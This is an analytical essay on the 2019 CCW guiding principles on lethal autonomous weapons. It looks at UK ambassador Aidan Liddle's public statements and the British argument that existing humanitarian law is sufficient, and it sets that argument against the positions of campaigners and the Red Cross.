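# Aidan Liddle and UK support for the 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons

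## The Geneva talks and the eleven guiding principles

In November 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on particular kinds of weapon, endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The convention uses this term for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The principles fill about a page, ban nothing and create no new legal duty. Governments that wanted opposite outcomes, including the United Kingdom, accepted all eleven. Aidan Liddle, who became the UK ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament (a separate Geneva body) in July 2018, represented the country while the CCW states agreed the text.

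### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in 1980. According to the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in annexed protocols, and member states can add new protocols. The five so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

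States join each of the convention's protocols separately. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 High Contracting Parties (the states that have joined the convention). Of these, 121 had joined Protocol I and only 99 had joined Protocol V. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that chose to join it. The difficulty is that all the member states must first agree to negotiate one.

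The CCW first took up autonomous weapons at three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any member state may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and campaign groups, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in a yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. More than eighty member states attended in 2018.

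The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, as do the annual meetings of the High Contracting Parties to which it reports. A text passes without a vote if no state objects, which gives every government what Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, calls "an absolute veto". Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that favours a ban, but the description of the rule is accurate. In November 2019, most delegations that spoke about incendiary weapons condemned them or expressed concern, and many wanted dedicated talks. Acheson (2019) reported in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* that two countries publicly opposed restoring the item to the agenda, and it stayed off.

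The rule still works this way. At the November 2026 review conference, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Russia rejected the word "negotiate" until it was replaced with "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m.

### The weapons and the law

CCW states have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others thought the talks could advance without one, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Part of the difficulty is technical, because autonomy comes in degrees, and a weapon may navigate by itself while a person still picks its targets. By 2019 states generally agreed to concentrate on two "critical functions", selecting a target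 and engaging it, but they agreed on little else. India suggested the ability to learn or to redefine a mission as the distinguishing feature of these weapons, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. In August 2019 the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, since many existing weapons already have some. The guiding principles avoid the problem by using a loose phrase, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which states have not had to define.

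International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whatever weapons they use. Three of its duties recur throughout the Geneva talks. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take feasible steps to spare civilians. IHL also applies long before any fighting, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

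### From ten principles to eleven

Several of the principles date from the GGE's first report, in 2017, in which states affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons and that the talks should not hamper civilian research. In August 2018, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, the group agreed ten "possible guiding principles".

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the group in 2019. He had seven official meeting days, three fewer than his predecessor, and added three days of informal sessions. He also circulated draft conclusions, which he describes in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). His paper for May arranged these conclusions under the ten existing principles. For June he proposed turning some of the conclusions into new principles.

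The delegations agreed on only one new principle, and they argued over whether it should include the term "human control". Most states used that term for what a person must keep over a weapon. The United States preferred "human judgement", and Australia also criticised "control" as open to contradictory readings. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record that the phrase was removed from the final report at American insistence. Acheson names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the other most vocal opponents of using it in the new principle. The two accounts are compatible, though Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin also list Britain among the states that offered alternative wording "in the spirit of compromise". Every delegation could accept the term "human-machine interaction". The session, of which Liddle gave his own account, ended at 3:08 a.m. on 22 August.

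The GGE recommended dropping the word "possible" and inserting the new principle as (c), which moved each later principle down one letter. Accountability, for example, went from (c) in 2018 to (d), so a principle cited by letter in a document from early 2019 may have a different letter in the final list.

The High Contracting Parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019 and endorsed the eleven guiding principles, which are annexed to the meeting's final report, the United Nations' *Informe final* (2019). The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the addition on human-machine interaction, calling it a complement to the earlier ten (ICRC, 2019). LeGrone notes in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* that the parties could not agree at the same meeting to start formal work on a legal instrument.

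### What the principles ask of states

In a short preamble, the group affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its continued work, and noted that the new technologies pose "potential challenges" to IHL.

Principles (a) and (h) concern the law in general. By accepting (a), a state accepts that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones, so no government can claim that a new machine falls outside the rules, though none had done so. Principle (a) does not settle the separate dispute over whether the existing rules suffice. Under (h), states are invited to consider how the technology might help in "upholding compliance" with IHL. The United States, its main sponsor, had argued that more accurate targeting could make civilians safer.

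Three more principles deal with people. Under (b), states must keep human beings responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and should consider this from a weapon's design through to its use. Under (c), the interaction between people and the machine should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount of interaction needed depends on the operational context and the system's capabilities. The principle sets no minimum, and an officer who approves each strike and one who only sets a mission's area and duration beforehand are both interacting with the weapon. Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, partly by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

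In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), published by the British campaign and research group Article 36, Richard Moyes pointed out that a commander could be formally accountable for a system with so much freedom of action that nobody could reasonably hold the commander responsible for the result. A state could put a commander in this position and still satisfy the wording of principle (d).

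Principle (e) covers legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The wording closely follows the corresponding article of Additional Protocol I. The principle opens by referring to states' existing obligations. On Moyes's reading, this ties the duty to that treaty and avoids implying that the whole duty binds every state as customary law. A state outside the protocol, such as the United States, takes on no new obligation by endorsing the principle.

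Under principle (f), states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of terrorists acquiring them and of proliferation. Under principle (g), states should make risk assessment and mitigation part of design, development, testing and deployment. Principle (g) covers emerging technologies in "any weapons systems", and Moyes saw some promise in it, though he thought little of most of the list. Such an assessment could include harm that builds up over many attacks, which IHL's attack-by-attack tests miss.

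Principles (i) and (j) set limits on policymakers. Under (i), states should not anthropomorphise the technology when they draft measures. A rule that a machine must "respect proportionality", for example, would assign a human duty to an object. Under (j), discussions and measures in the CCW should not hamper "peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies", a term the text does not define.

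In the last principle, (k), states affirmed that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject and that the convention seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. The word "an" leaves room for other frameworks, and in 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was already proposing to move the issue to the UN General Assembly if the Geneva talks stalled.

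The principles use "must" only in (b), (d) and (e), which cover human responsibility, accountability and legal review. Most governments thought these three restated duties they already had. The principles use "should" where they cover newer ground.

### Legal status, and how opponents could agree

The principles are political commitments that appear in the annex to a meeting report. States did not sign or ratify them, and there is no procedure for dealing with a state that ignores them. Some, such as (a) and (e), repeat law that already binds states.

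The preamble also affirms the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures". A state can therefore endorse all eleven and then either call for a treaty or oppose one without contradicting itself. Moyes concluded that the principles were guidance for further work and not an end in themselves. France and Germany gave them more weight by attaching the same eleven to a political declaration under the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping they promoted. Moyes remarked that this let them argue they had kept an earlier promise of a declaration, even though the content had not changed.

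At the end of 2019, thirty states wanted a treaty ban, by the campaign's count, and several dozen supported some form of binding legal framework. France and Germany wanted a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. Portugal proposed compiling existing law and good practices in a document modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing law was sufficient.

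Governments on both sides of the treaty debate could cite the principles. A government that opposed a treaty could use (a) to argue that existing law was sufficient because it already applied fully, and could cite (h) on the benefits of the technology. A government that wanted a treaty could point to the "potential challenges" in the preamble, the place given to ethics, and (b) and (c), which describe a human role but leave it to be defined. The principles record agreement on premises but not on what follows from them. According to the chair's summary, delegations reaffirmed that IHL applies to all weapons but disagreed over whether it was sufficient.

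Supporters of a treaty gave up the term "human control", which most participants used, in return for a promise of more talks. Their opponents conceded very little. Campaigners concluded that it was unwise to rely on the principles.

### The mandate for 2020 and 2021

The treaty supporters did obtain a timetable. In November 2019 the High Contracting Parties told the GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" and to report to their annual meeting in 2020 and to the Sixth Review Conference in 2021. At review conferences, held every five years, the parties examine how the whole convention is operating. The 2016 conference had created the GGE, so the 2021 conference was the natural time to decide on the group's work.

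The group was to draw on the guiding principles, "which it may further develop and elaborate", new discussion of legal, technological and military aspects, and its own conclusions since 2017. It was to make recommendations, again by consensus, on clarifying, considering and developing parts of what the mandate called the "normative and operational framework" for LAWS.

States disagreed over whether to include the word "development" in the mandate. Russia argued that the GGE could not widen its own mandate and that the matter belonged to the 2021 conference. The August session left the decision to November, when the word was added. The reference to a "normative and operational framework" was even more ambiguous. Gjorgjinski suggested that the normative part might define, if possible, which types and degrees of autonomy were acceptable in selecting and attacking targets, while the operational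 part might collect best practice for weapons within those limits. But a normative framework need not be a legal one, and the mandate did not require anyone to treat it as one.

States also disagreed about how many days to meet. Almost all wanted thirty days over 2020 and 2021, but Russia, citing the convention's poor finances, would accept only twenty. They compromised on ten days in 2020, under Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, and between ten and twenty in 2021.

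The 2020 sessions were moved from summer to autumn and led to a chair's summary the following April, but no agreed substantive report. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) reports that in December 2021 a majority of states called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but the group still could not agree on how to proceed. The Review Conference met the next week and gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022.

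## What Liddle said, and what the UK delegation said

Aidan Liddle arrived in Geneva at the end of July 2018 as Permanent Representative to the Conference on Disarmament. He had spent fifteen years in the Foreign Office, with postings in Brussels, Islamabad and Stockholm. His new job covered nuclear, biological and conventional disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation, so autonomous weapons were one of many subjects he handled. Between October 2018 and June 2019 he published nine posts on the Foreign Office's blog site. Most are about nuclear treaties, space or the UK's four-week presidency of the Conference, and none has autonomous weapons in its title.

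### Liddle's own texts, 2019 to 2022

Liddle does raise the subject in his *Disarmament Blog* (2019) on 16 January 2019, near the end of a survey of the coming year, after covering the nuclear, biological, landmine and arms trade treaties. He promised that the UK would work hard in the GGE to develop the ten principles of 2018 and "get deeper into the question of human control over weapon systems". His wording is a little surprising, given that the British delegation opposed putting "human control" into the new principle that August. But a government can be willing to discuss a question and still oppose putting the phrase in an agreed text.

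Liddle's fullest account of the talks is one paragraph in his *Disarmament blog* (2019) of 2 September, which also covers biological weapons and the Arms Trade Treaty. He called autonomous weapons "a hugely complex area" and regretted the cut from ten meeting days to seven, which left the discussions "somewhat squeezed". By his account, the group finished at 3.15am on the Thursday, seven minutes later than the campaigners reported. The delegations had agreed to recommend an eleventh principle and a two-year programme leading up to the 2021 Review Conference. Liddle described both as "important developments" and took them as a sign of collective progress.

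Acheson, reporting the same night, found the content disappointing and the plan for the next two years unambitious. For a diplomat in a body where any state can block a text, an agreed report is an achievement in itself, whereas Acheson judged the report by whether it brought limits on the weapons any closer. Liddle did not tell his readers what the eleventh principle was about, or that delegations had disputed its wording.

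One phrase in Liddle's September post is too loose to establish the UK's legal position or to show that he dissented from it. He wrote that the group spends much of its time on how the existing legal framework might govern military uses of machine learning, and on "what more the international community should do to develop it". Read literally, this assumes that the legal framework needs further development, which a government that considers existing law sufficient would not normally say. But Liddle was describing the group's discussions, in which many governments wanted a treaty, and states can develop a framework through guidance and shared practice as well as through new law.

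In October, Liddle spoke twice in New York at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the general debate, he named nuclear non-proliferation and outer space as the UK's main priorities and did not mention autonomous weapons (Liddle 2019, *UN General Assembly 74th session*). He discussed them in the later debate on conventional arms, where he called the CCW "a vital arms control instrument" and welcomed the GGE's progress (Liddle, *UN General Assembly 74th Session, First Committee*). He looked forward to "the formal endorsement of the Guiding Principles" at the November meeting and welcomed the continuation of the group's mandate to 2021, which the High Contracting Parties had not yet approved.

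This did not make clear whether the UK wanted a treaty, but its position was publicly known. In *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham and Kantack (2020) counted 41 states that raised the subject in the First Committee that year. They also reproduced the campaign's list, dated 25 October 2019, of governments that did not support negotiating new international law on these weapons. The UK is on the list, with Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States.

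Three January posts complete the series. Liddle's *Disarmament blog* (2020) has one sentence on the GGE, which now had to produce recommendations on the "normative and operational framework". Liddle did not explain what the UK took that phrase to mean, although states disagreed about its meaning. He ended by promising more later.

In *Disarmament in 2021*, Liddle (2021) reported that the CCW had been unable to complete its 2020 meetings during the pandemic because of objections to holding expert meetings virtually. He wondered whether the parties could make up the lost time or would have to postpone the Review Conference to 2022. He did not mention autonomous weapons by name, and said his own focus in conventional arms in 2021 would be the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose presidency the UK was about to take on.

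A year later, the subject had become a higher priority for the UK. The *Disarmament blog* (2022), a first-person post of 11 January on the same site, lists autonomous weapons among the UK's major priorities for the year. The Foreign Office had by then become the FCDO. The post presents the GGE's renewed mandate as a shift from deliberating on principles to considering proposals and possible measures. It acknowledges that "some delegations and civil society organisations" had wanted to start negotiating a treaty immediately. "Some" is an understatement if, as the campaigners reported, a majority of states had wanted this. The post responds to the treaty supporters that the renewed mandate presses every side to come forward with proposals, which is an argument about procedure and leaves open whether the law needs changing.

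### Policy and personal belief

Liddle does not use the words "international humanitarian law" in any of these texts, or argue that existing law is enough, which was the central British argument in Geneva. This is largely because the blog posts are newsletters for a general audience, each covering at least three treaties, and the October speech had to fit landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and the arms trade into a few minutes. The omission does not show that he doubted the argument.

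The speeches are also poor evidence of what Liddle himself thought. An ambassador speaks on instructions, so he would have had to say much the same if he disagreed. The government's website introduces his first October speech as a "national statement about UK policy", and in both speeches he aligned the UK with the European Union's statement before adding remarks "in a national capacity". If he had misdescribed British policy in front of the First Committee, the government would have had to correct him, so the speeches are good evidence of what it was prepared to say in public.

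The blog is less formal, and Liddle writes as "I" throughout. But he wrote it under his official title on a government site, where a serving diplomat would not publicly disagree with ministers. He comes closest to stating a personal belief in the January 2019 post, where he says he is convinced that multilateral disarmament and arms control contribute to peace and security. Few people in his line of work would disagree. There is plenty of evidence that the UK opposed a treaty, but none in these texts that Liddle personally opposed one.

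### Who spoke for the UK in 2019

The delegation was busier than Liddle's few sentences might suggest. At the GGE's March 2019 session it spoke on all five substantive agenda items, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019):

| Date | Agenda item | The UK's place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Potential military applications | 21st of 26 |
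| 25 March | Characteristics of the weapons | 25th of 27 |
| 26 March | Challenges to humanitarian law | 6th of 31 |
| 26 March | The human element in the use of force | 2nd, after the European Union |
| 27 March | Possible options for addressing the challenges | 3rd, after the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement |

The UK was the first country to speak solely on its own behalf about both the human element and the policy options. Speaking early suggests that the delegation had come with prepared positions on these two items, the most contested ones, though it does not prove influence.

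In August the UK delegation spoke once on the 20th, about the chair's draft recommendations, and once on the 21st, when delegations discussed the conclusions and recommendations together. Two entries seem few for a delegation that Acheson describes as one of the most vocal opponents of the term "human control". None of the thirty-six interventions listed for the discussion of the draft report's conclusions is British. However, Reaching Critical Will lists no speakers under the draft report's recommendations, so the lists probably end before the session did, and delegations also negotiate wording outside the formal discussion. Acheson may well be right about what the British delegates did, but the lists do not confirm it.

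Acheson argued, less convincingly, that governments resisted the term because they were already investing in weapons with less human control. For the UK, Acheson cited a government call for proposals, issued a week earlier, to help unmanned military systems "operate in challenging environments". The call is evidence of British interest in autonomy, but it is weak evidence about targeting, since a vehicle that can cross difficult terrain on its own need not choose what to shoot at.

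None of this establishes whether Liddle delivered any of the interventions, because the speaker always appears only as "United Kingdom (Mr.)". The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for the March and August sessions does not show this either, because it records who registered rather than who spoke.

At the November meeting of the High Contracting Parties, for example, "Mr." could be any of three men in the British delegation. The United Nations (2019) list of participants names Liddle as head of the six-person delegation and Michaela Miller, who ran the Foreign Office's work on conventional arms, as his alternate. The other two men were Simon Cleobury, Liddle's deputy in Geneva, and David Walker, a lieutenant-colonel in the government's Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. A head of delegation often gives the opening statement and leaves detailed points to a deputy or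 a specialist, but that is only a custom.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) lists the UK as speaking in the general debate, on the GGE's report and on the convention's finances, and then six times on the last day, as the parties went through the final report. Russia spoke seventeen times in that discussion, and five of the six British interventions come directly before or after a Russian one. The two delegations may have been arguing over the text, but with so many Russian entries on the list, the pattern could also be chance.

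Searches of UN documents have turned up no British text from the GGE's 2019 sessions or its September 2020 session, and no name for the person who spoke. Such records may still exist. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, has a page for the statements and summary records of the November 2019 meeting, and UN summary records usually name each speaker. A published statement might not name the speaker, because delegations often submit statements under the country's name alone. The United Kingdom's *Item 5*, a 2023 statement on humanitarian law, is headed only "United Kingdom". It is safest to credit the 2019 interventions to the UK and to use Liddle's name only for the speeches and posts that carry it.

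### The disrupted sessions of 2020

States had scheduled the GGE's ten days for 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020. The pandemic prevented both sessions, and the group met for five days from 21 September instead. Gjorgjinski chaired again. Kārkliņš, whom the parties had chosen to lead the 2020 talks, presented a paper as the former chair on what national commentaries had in common.

Some delegates attended the meeting in Geneva and others joined online. Human Rights Watch counted 56 of the convention's 125 parties, down from 83 at the November 2019 meeting. Russia did not take part, and in the following months it objected to the hybrid format and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Under the consensus rule, a single party can keep a session's results out of an agreed report by refusing to recognise the session.

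The argument over the session's status contributed to a last-minute postponement of the High Contracting Parties' annual meeting, planned for 11–13 November. The parties did not reach a written agreement on a programme of work, meeting dates and office holders until April 2021. By then more than half of the two-year mandate had passed, and the GGE had met for five of its planned days.

In January 2021 Liddle mentioned objections to virtual meetings, which fits this dispute, though he did not name Russia. He had some sympathy with the complaint. He wrote that online tools had "allowed us to keep the wheels turning", but that diplomacy was "a face-to-face business" and nothing could replace talks in person on the most sensitive subjects. The British delegation had still taken part in the hybrid session in September, so it did not treat those talks as void.

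Speaker lists are again the source for what the UK did there. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) lists the UK four times, as "Mr." each time: in the general statements, on the human element, on military applications, and on the last day, when the group discussed possible recommendations. The UK is not on the lists for the characteristics of the weapons, the policy options or the challenges to humanitarian law, all of which it had spoken on in March 2019.

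The last of these gaps is the most striking, because the UK's main argument was that this law was sufficient. A likely explanation is that delegations had already given their views in writing. States and the Red Cross had filed thirty written submissions before the session, and the UK set out its position in writing that year. Recordings of the September meeting could show who the British speaker was and what he said.

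The GGE met informally in June 2021 and planned its next formal session for August, under the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve. States would then have four months before the Review Conference to agree on recommendations they had expected to spend two years preparing.

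## The claim that humanitarian law applies fully and is sufficient

In Geneva, the UK held that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. This is guiding principle (a), and no state disputed it. The UK also held that IHL is sufficient, so states need no new rules, but many governments disputed that.

A body of law can apply fully to a weapon and still prove inadequate. IHL already applied to anti-personnel landmines when CCW states restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, and when an overwhelming majority of the world's states banned them in 1997. Those governments had decided that the law's general duties, even with extra precautions, protected too few people. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a participant in the GGE's March 2019 session similarly said that IHL had not been enough for cluster munitions before they had their own treaty.

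"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. The law might make clear to a commander what is lawful and still allow things that many people find unacceptable. The UK mostly argued about the law's coverage, while its critics also worried about clarity and morality.

### The UK argument

In a November 2020 letter to the defence secretary, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) quoted the government's view that the existing framework was "more than sufficient". Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, reviewed the UK's contributions to the CCW for the organisation Article 36 and found the same assertion repeatedly. According to *It Takes a Village* (2020), an academic paper on responsibility for these weapons, the UK also considered its domestic arrangements for governing weapons sufficient.

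The government gave its reasons most fully in a four-page paper from 2024, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. It first argued that IHL binds every state and covers every military capability used in hostilities, with "no waivers or exemptions". In a 2023 statement to the GGE, *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, the government said that technology makes no difference because IHL regulates how armies use a weapon and what effect it has, so a rule against attacking civilians needs no amendment to cover a new means of attack.

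The next premise is that the law's duties fall on people. In the 2024 paper the government argues that neither state responsibility nor criminal law lets accountability pass to a machine. It had already gone through the individual rules in its *Group of Governmental Experts document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022). Distinction requires the ability to "observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement". Proportionality requires a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the military advantage and the expected harm. Commanders may use an autonomous system to help them take precautions, but they cannot delegate the duty to it. A commander who deploys a weapon without being able to make these judgements is therefore already breaking the law.

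The government's last premise is that new weapons undergo legal reviews. Additional Protocol I requires states to conduct these reviews and to provide legal advisers for commanders during operations. The government concludes that there is "no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomous weapons.

Humanitarian law could apply to every weapon and everyone who uses one, yet still not give clear or acceptable answers. To argue that the law is sufficient, the UK must also assume that people who apply its duties in good faith will arrive at the right limits on a weapon's autonomy. In 2019 and 2020, the UK had quite definite ideas about what those limits were.

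### Control through limits on the weapon

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a general description such as the heat, shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it does not pick the particular object. On the UK's account, as Moyes summarised it in 2020, people can still control such a weapon by restricting:

- the target profile
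- how long the weapon operates
- where it operates
- how many times it can apply force

The operator must also be able to understand how the weapon works, which depends on both design and training. The limits should be tighter in some contexts than in others.

Under this approach, nobody has to approve each strike. According to the chair's summary of the 2019 talks, published by the United Nations, several other delegations thought that control depended on being able to intervene after a weapon is activated. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene, and that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision.

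In *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*, Moyes (2019) distinguished "control by design", which concerns how a system functions in the abstract, from "control in use". A target profile is mainly a matter of design. Area and duration are typically matters of use, and a commander has to set them for each operation.

### An invented example

Suppose a commander wants to open a route for aircraft through coastal air defences. The commander launches a weapon that circles, detects the emissions of one type of air-defence radar and dives on the source. The weapon can operate only inside a square 10 kilometres on each side, for two hours, and can strike at most three times.

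To distinguish military targets from civilian objects, as the law requires, the commander must know exactly which signals trigger the weapon and what else in the area might produce them. Military radars are easier to target lawfully than many other objects because they are military objectives by their nature and their status rarely changes. But a civilian radar at an airport or on a ship might resemble one, and the enemy might fake the signal. Staff can check for these problems if the area is small.

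Proportionality requires the commander to estimate who will be near each radar when the weapon strikes, and the military value of destroying that radar. If the strikes all serve one finite operation against the air defences, the commander may judge the value of each strike as part of that operation. The commander must still count the civilians at risk from each strike separately, and a mobile radar may be parked beside a block of flats.

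Precautions include verifying the targets, keeping the information about them current until launch, and calling off the attack if something changes. If the weapon has no communications link, the commander cannot call off the attack once it is launched, and must consider whether another weapon could do the job with less danger to civilians.

Suppose the same weapon searches a square 100 kilometres on each side for three days. The area multiplied by the time is now 3,600 times larger. If false matches occur independently at a steady rate *r* per square kilometre per hour, the chance of at least one over an area *A* and a time *T* is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). At a rate of one per 20,000 square-kilometre-hours, the chance is about 1% in the small operation. In the large one, the commander should expect 36 false matches. The limit of three strikes caps the damage but does not make any of the three more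 likely to hit a real target.

The formula also does not account for the commander's information going out of date. By the third day, the front may have moved, families may be sheltering beside a radar, or the radar's crew may have surrendered. The commander cannot judge whether a strike is proportionate without knowing roughly when and where it will happen.

The launch becomes unlawful at some duration between two hours and three days, but IHL sets no limit in hours or square kilometres. A defender of the UK position can call this a strength, since three days might be reasonable over empty ocean and reckless over a suburb. A critic can reply that a commander needs a rule to make that judgement.

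### Disagreement over what the law requires

In its November 2019 commentary on the guiding principles, the organisation Article 36 objected that principle (a) defeats a "straw man". No state had argued the opposite. Article 36 also objected that the principle leaves out the limits on where and when IHL applies. IHL governs armed conflict, and a police force or border guard using the same weapon in peacetime would be subject mainly to human rights law, which the principles do not mention. The 2024 UK paper is more careful, tying the claim to capabilities used in planning and conducting hostilities.

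In a March 2020 analysis, Moyes wrote that the UK could argue that existing law requires a human commander to set the area and duration of a weapon's use, and requires an operator to be able to understand the weapon. Other states might not read the law that way. Moyes saw these differences as evidence against the claim that the law was adequate.

These differences are good evidence that the law is unclear, but weaker evidence that its content is wrong. States disagree about proportionality in ordinary bombing too, and they would disagree about the wording of a new treaty. But some of the differences are basic, such as the unsettled question of whether a weapon that can strike many times carries out one attack or several. If each radar strike is a separate attack, the commander must be able to justify every one. If all three days count as one attack, the military value of the radars might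 be weighed against the harm from a mistaken strike. The UK is among the states that assess military advantage from an attack considered as a whole, so its reading affects the answer.

The US government opposed new law, but its delegation told the GGE in September 2020 that "much more work can be done on IHL" and that understanding how IHL applied was critical to implementing the other principles (*An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies*, 2020). The same week, Human Rights Watch (2020) told the group that, after more than seven years of talks, states still had many doubts about whether the law was sufficient.

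The UK answers that states should work out together how the law applies and write down the results. Its 2022 paper proposed a manual for this purpose. This is a sensible reply, but the UK concedes part of the objection by making it. The paper left states to discuss questions such as whether a weapon needs operational limits, where human control must be present, and whether machine learning makes a fresh legal review necessary. The UK would have had less reason to raise these questions if existing law already answered them clearly.

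Legal reviews also cannot establish on their own that existing law is sufficient. A review considers a weapon's normal or expected uses, so the radar weapon might pass and still be unlawful to use in a particular city. In the March 2019 session, one participant called reviews necessary but not enough, because commanders would find it increasingly hard to understand the systems they used. The UK replies that checks continue after the review. The 2024 paper calls for field testing, training and feedback throughout a weapon's life, including after changes to the system or to the place where it operates.

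Campaigners suspected that this emphasis on the whole life of a weapon would move responsibility away from the battlefield, and warned in a 2020 letter that the UK's idea of control might concentrate on research and development. The 2024 paper responds that command accountability does not shift to developers, and that commanders and the weapon's trained operators are accountable once it is deployed.

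### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts nearly every premise of the British argument but rejects its conclusion. It published a position on these weapons in May 2021 and set out its legal reasoning in an October 2025 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The paper argues that humanitarian law is technology-neutral, that only people can fulfil its duties, and that it already prohibits some autonomous weapons. According to the paper, using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. Weapons that go on learning after launch would probably be prohibited for this reason, as would some complex swarms.

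But the ICRC believes existing law "does not hold all the answers" and wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and the treaty would limit the duration, area and scale of their use. Someone would have to supervise each weapon and be able to deactivate it in time, or the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself where necessary.

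Much of this resembles the limits the UK described in 2019 and 2020. The ICRC also says its recommendations are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of them, so a British official could fairly ask what a treaty would add.

The ICRC argues that a treaty is needed partly for legal certainty, since states disagree about which limits existing law implies. It also doubts that present restraint will last. Most autonomous weapons now attack missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under human supervision, but armed forces are developing swarms and weapons for a wider range of targets. Some of the ICRC's proposals also go beyond the general rules of IHL, which tolerate some incidental harm to civilians. The treaty would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

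In its 2023 statement, the UK had already responded to the general argument for new prohibitions. It said that the bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons concern effects, whereas autonomy is neither a type of weapon nor an effect. It also argued that a ban written around today's technology would quickly become outdated.

The distinction does not fit every existing treaty. The landmine ban covers mines that a person sets off by presence, proximity or contact, so it depends on how the weapon is triggered. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons partly because each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target. States have therefore made rules about how weapons find targets. The worry that rules will become obsolete is a stronger argument against banning a particular technique than against limiting where and for how long a weapon can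 operate, because those limits would mean the same whatever software it ran.

### Machines that target people

The legal difficulty is greatest when the target is a person. In *Targeting people*, written for the organisation Article 36, Brehm (2019) sets out the duty to spare anyone who is surrendering, or who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected. The ICRC gives examples of how hard this would be with a sensor. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to raise it and fire. Some states understand a white flag as surrender, while others understand it only as a request to talk.

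The UK can reply that a weapon used without regard to these protections is already unlawful, and its 2022 paper says this about distinction. The reply is legally sound, but it leaves each government to decide whether its own weapon is good enough.

The ethical objection is that a human being should make the decision to kill another, and that matching a body to a profile is no substitute for that decision. This objection would remain even if the sensors were perfect. Moyes noted in 2020 that the current legal framework leaves out some moral considerations. The UK had some sympathy with this view. Its 2020 working paper gave "preserving dignity" and assigning responsibility as reasons for keeping human control, and dignity in this sense means more than complying with the rules on targeting.

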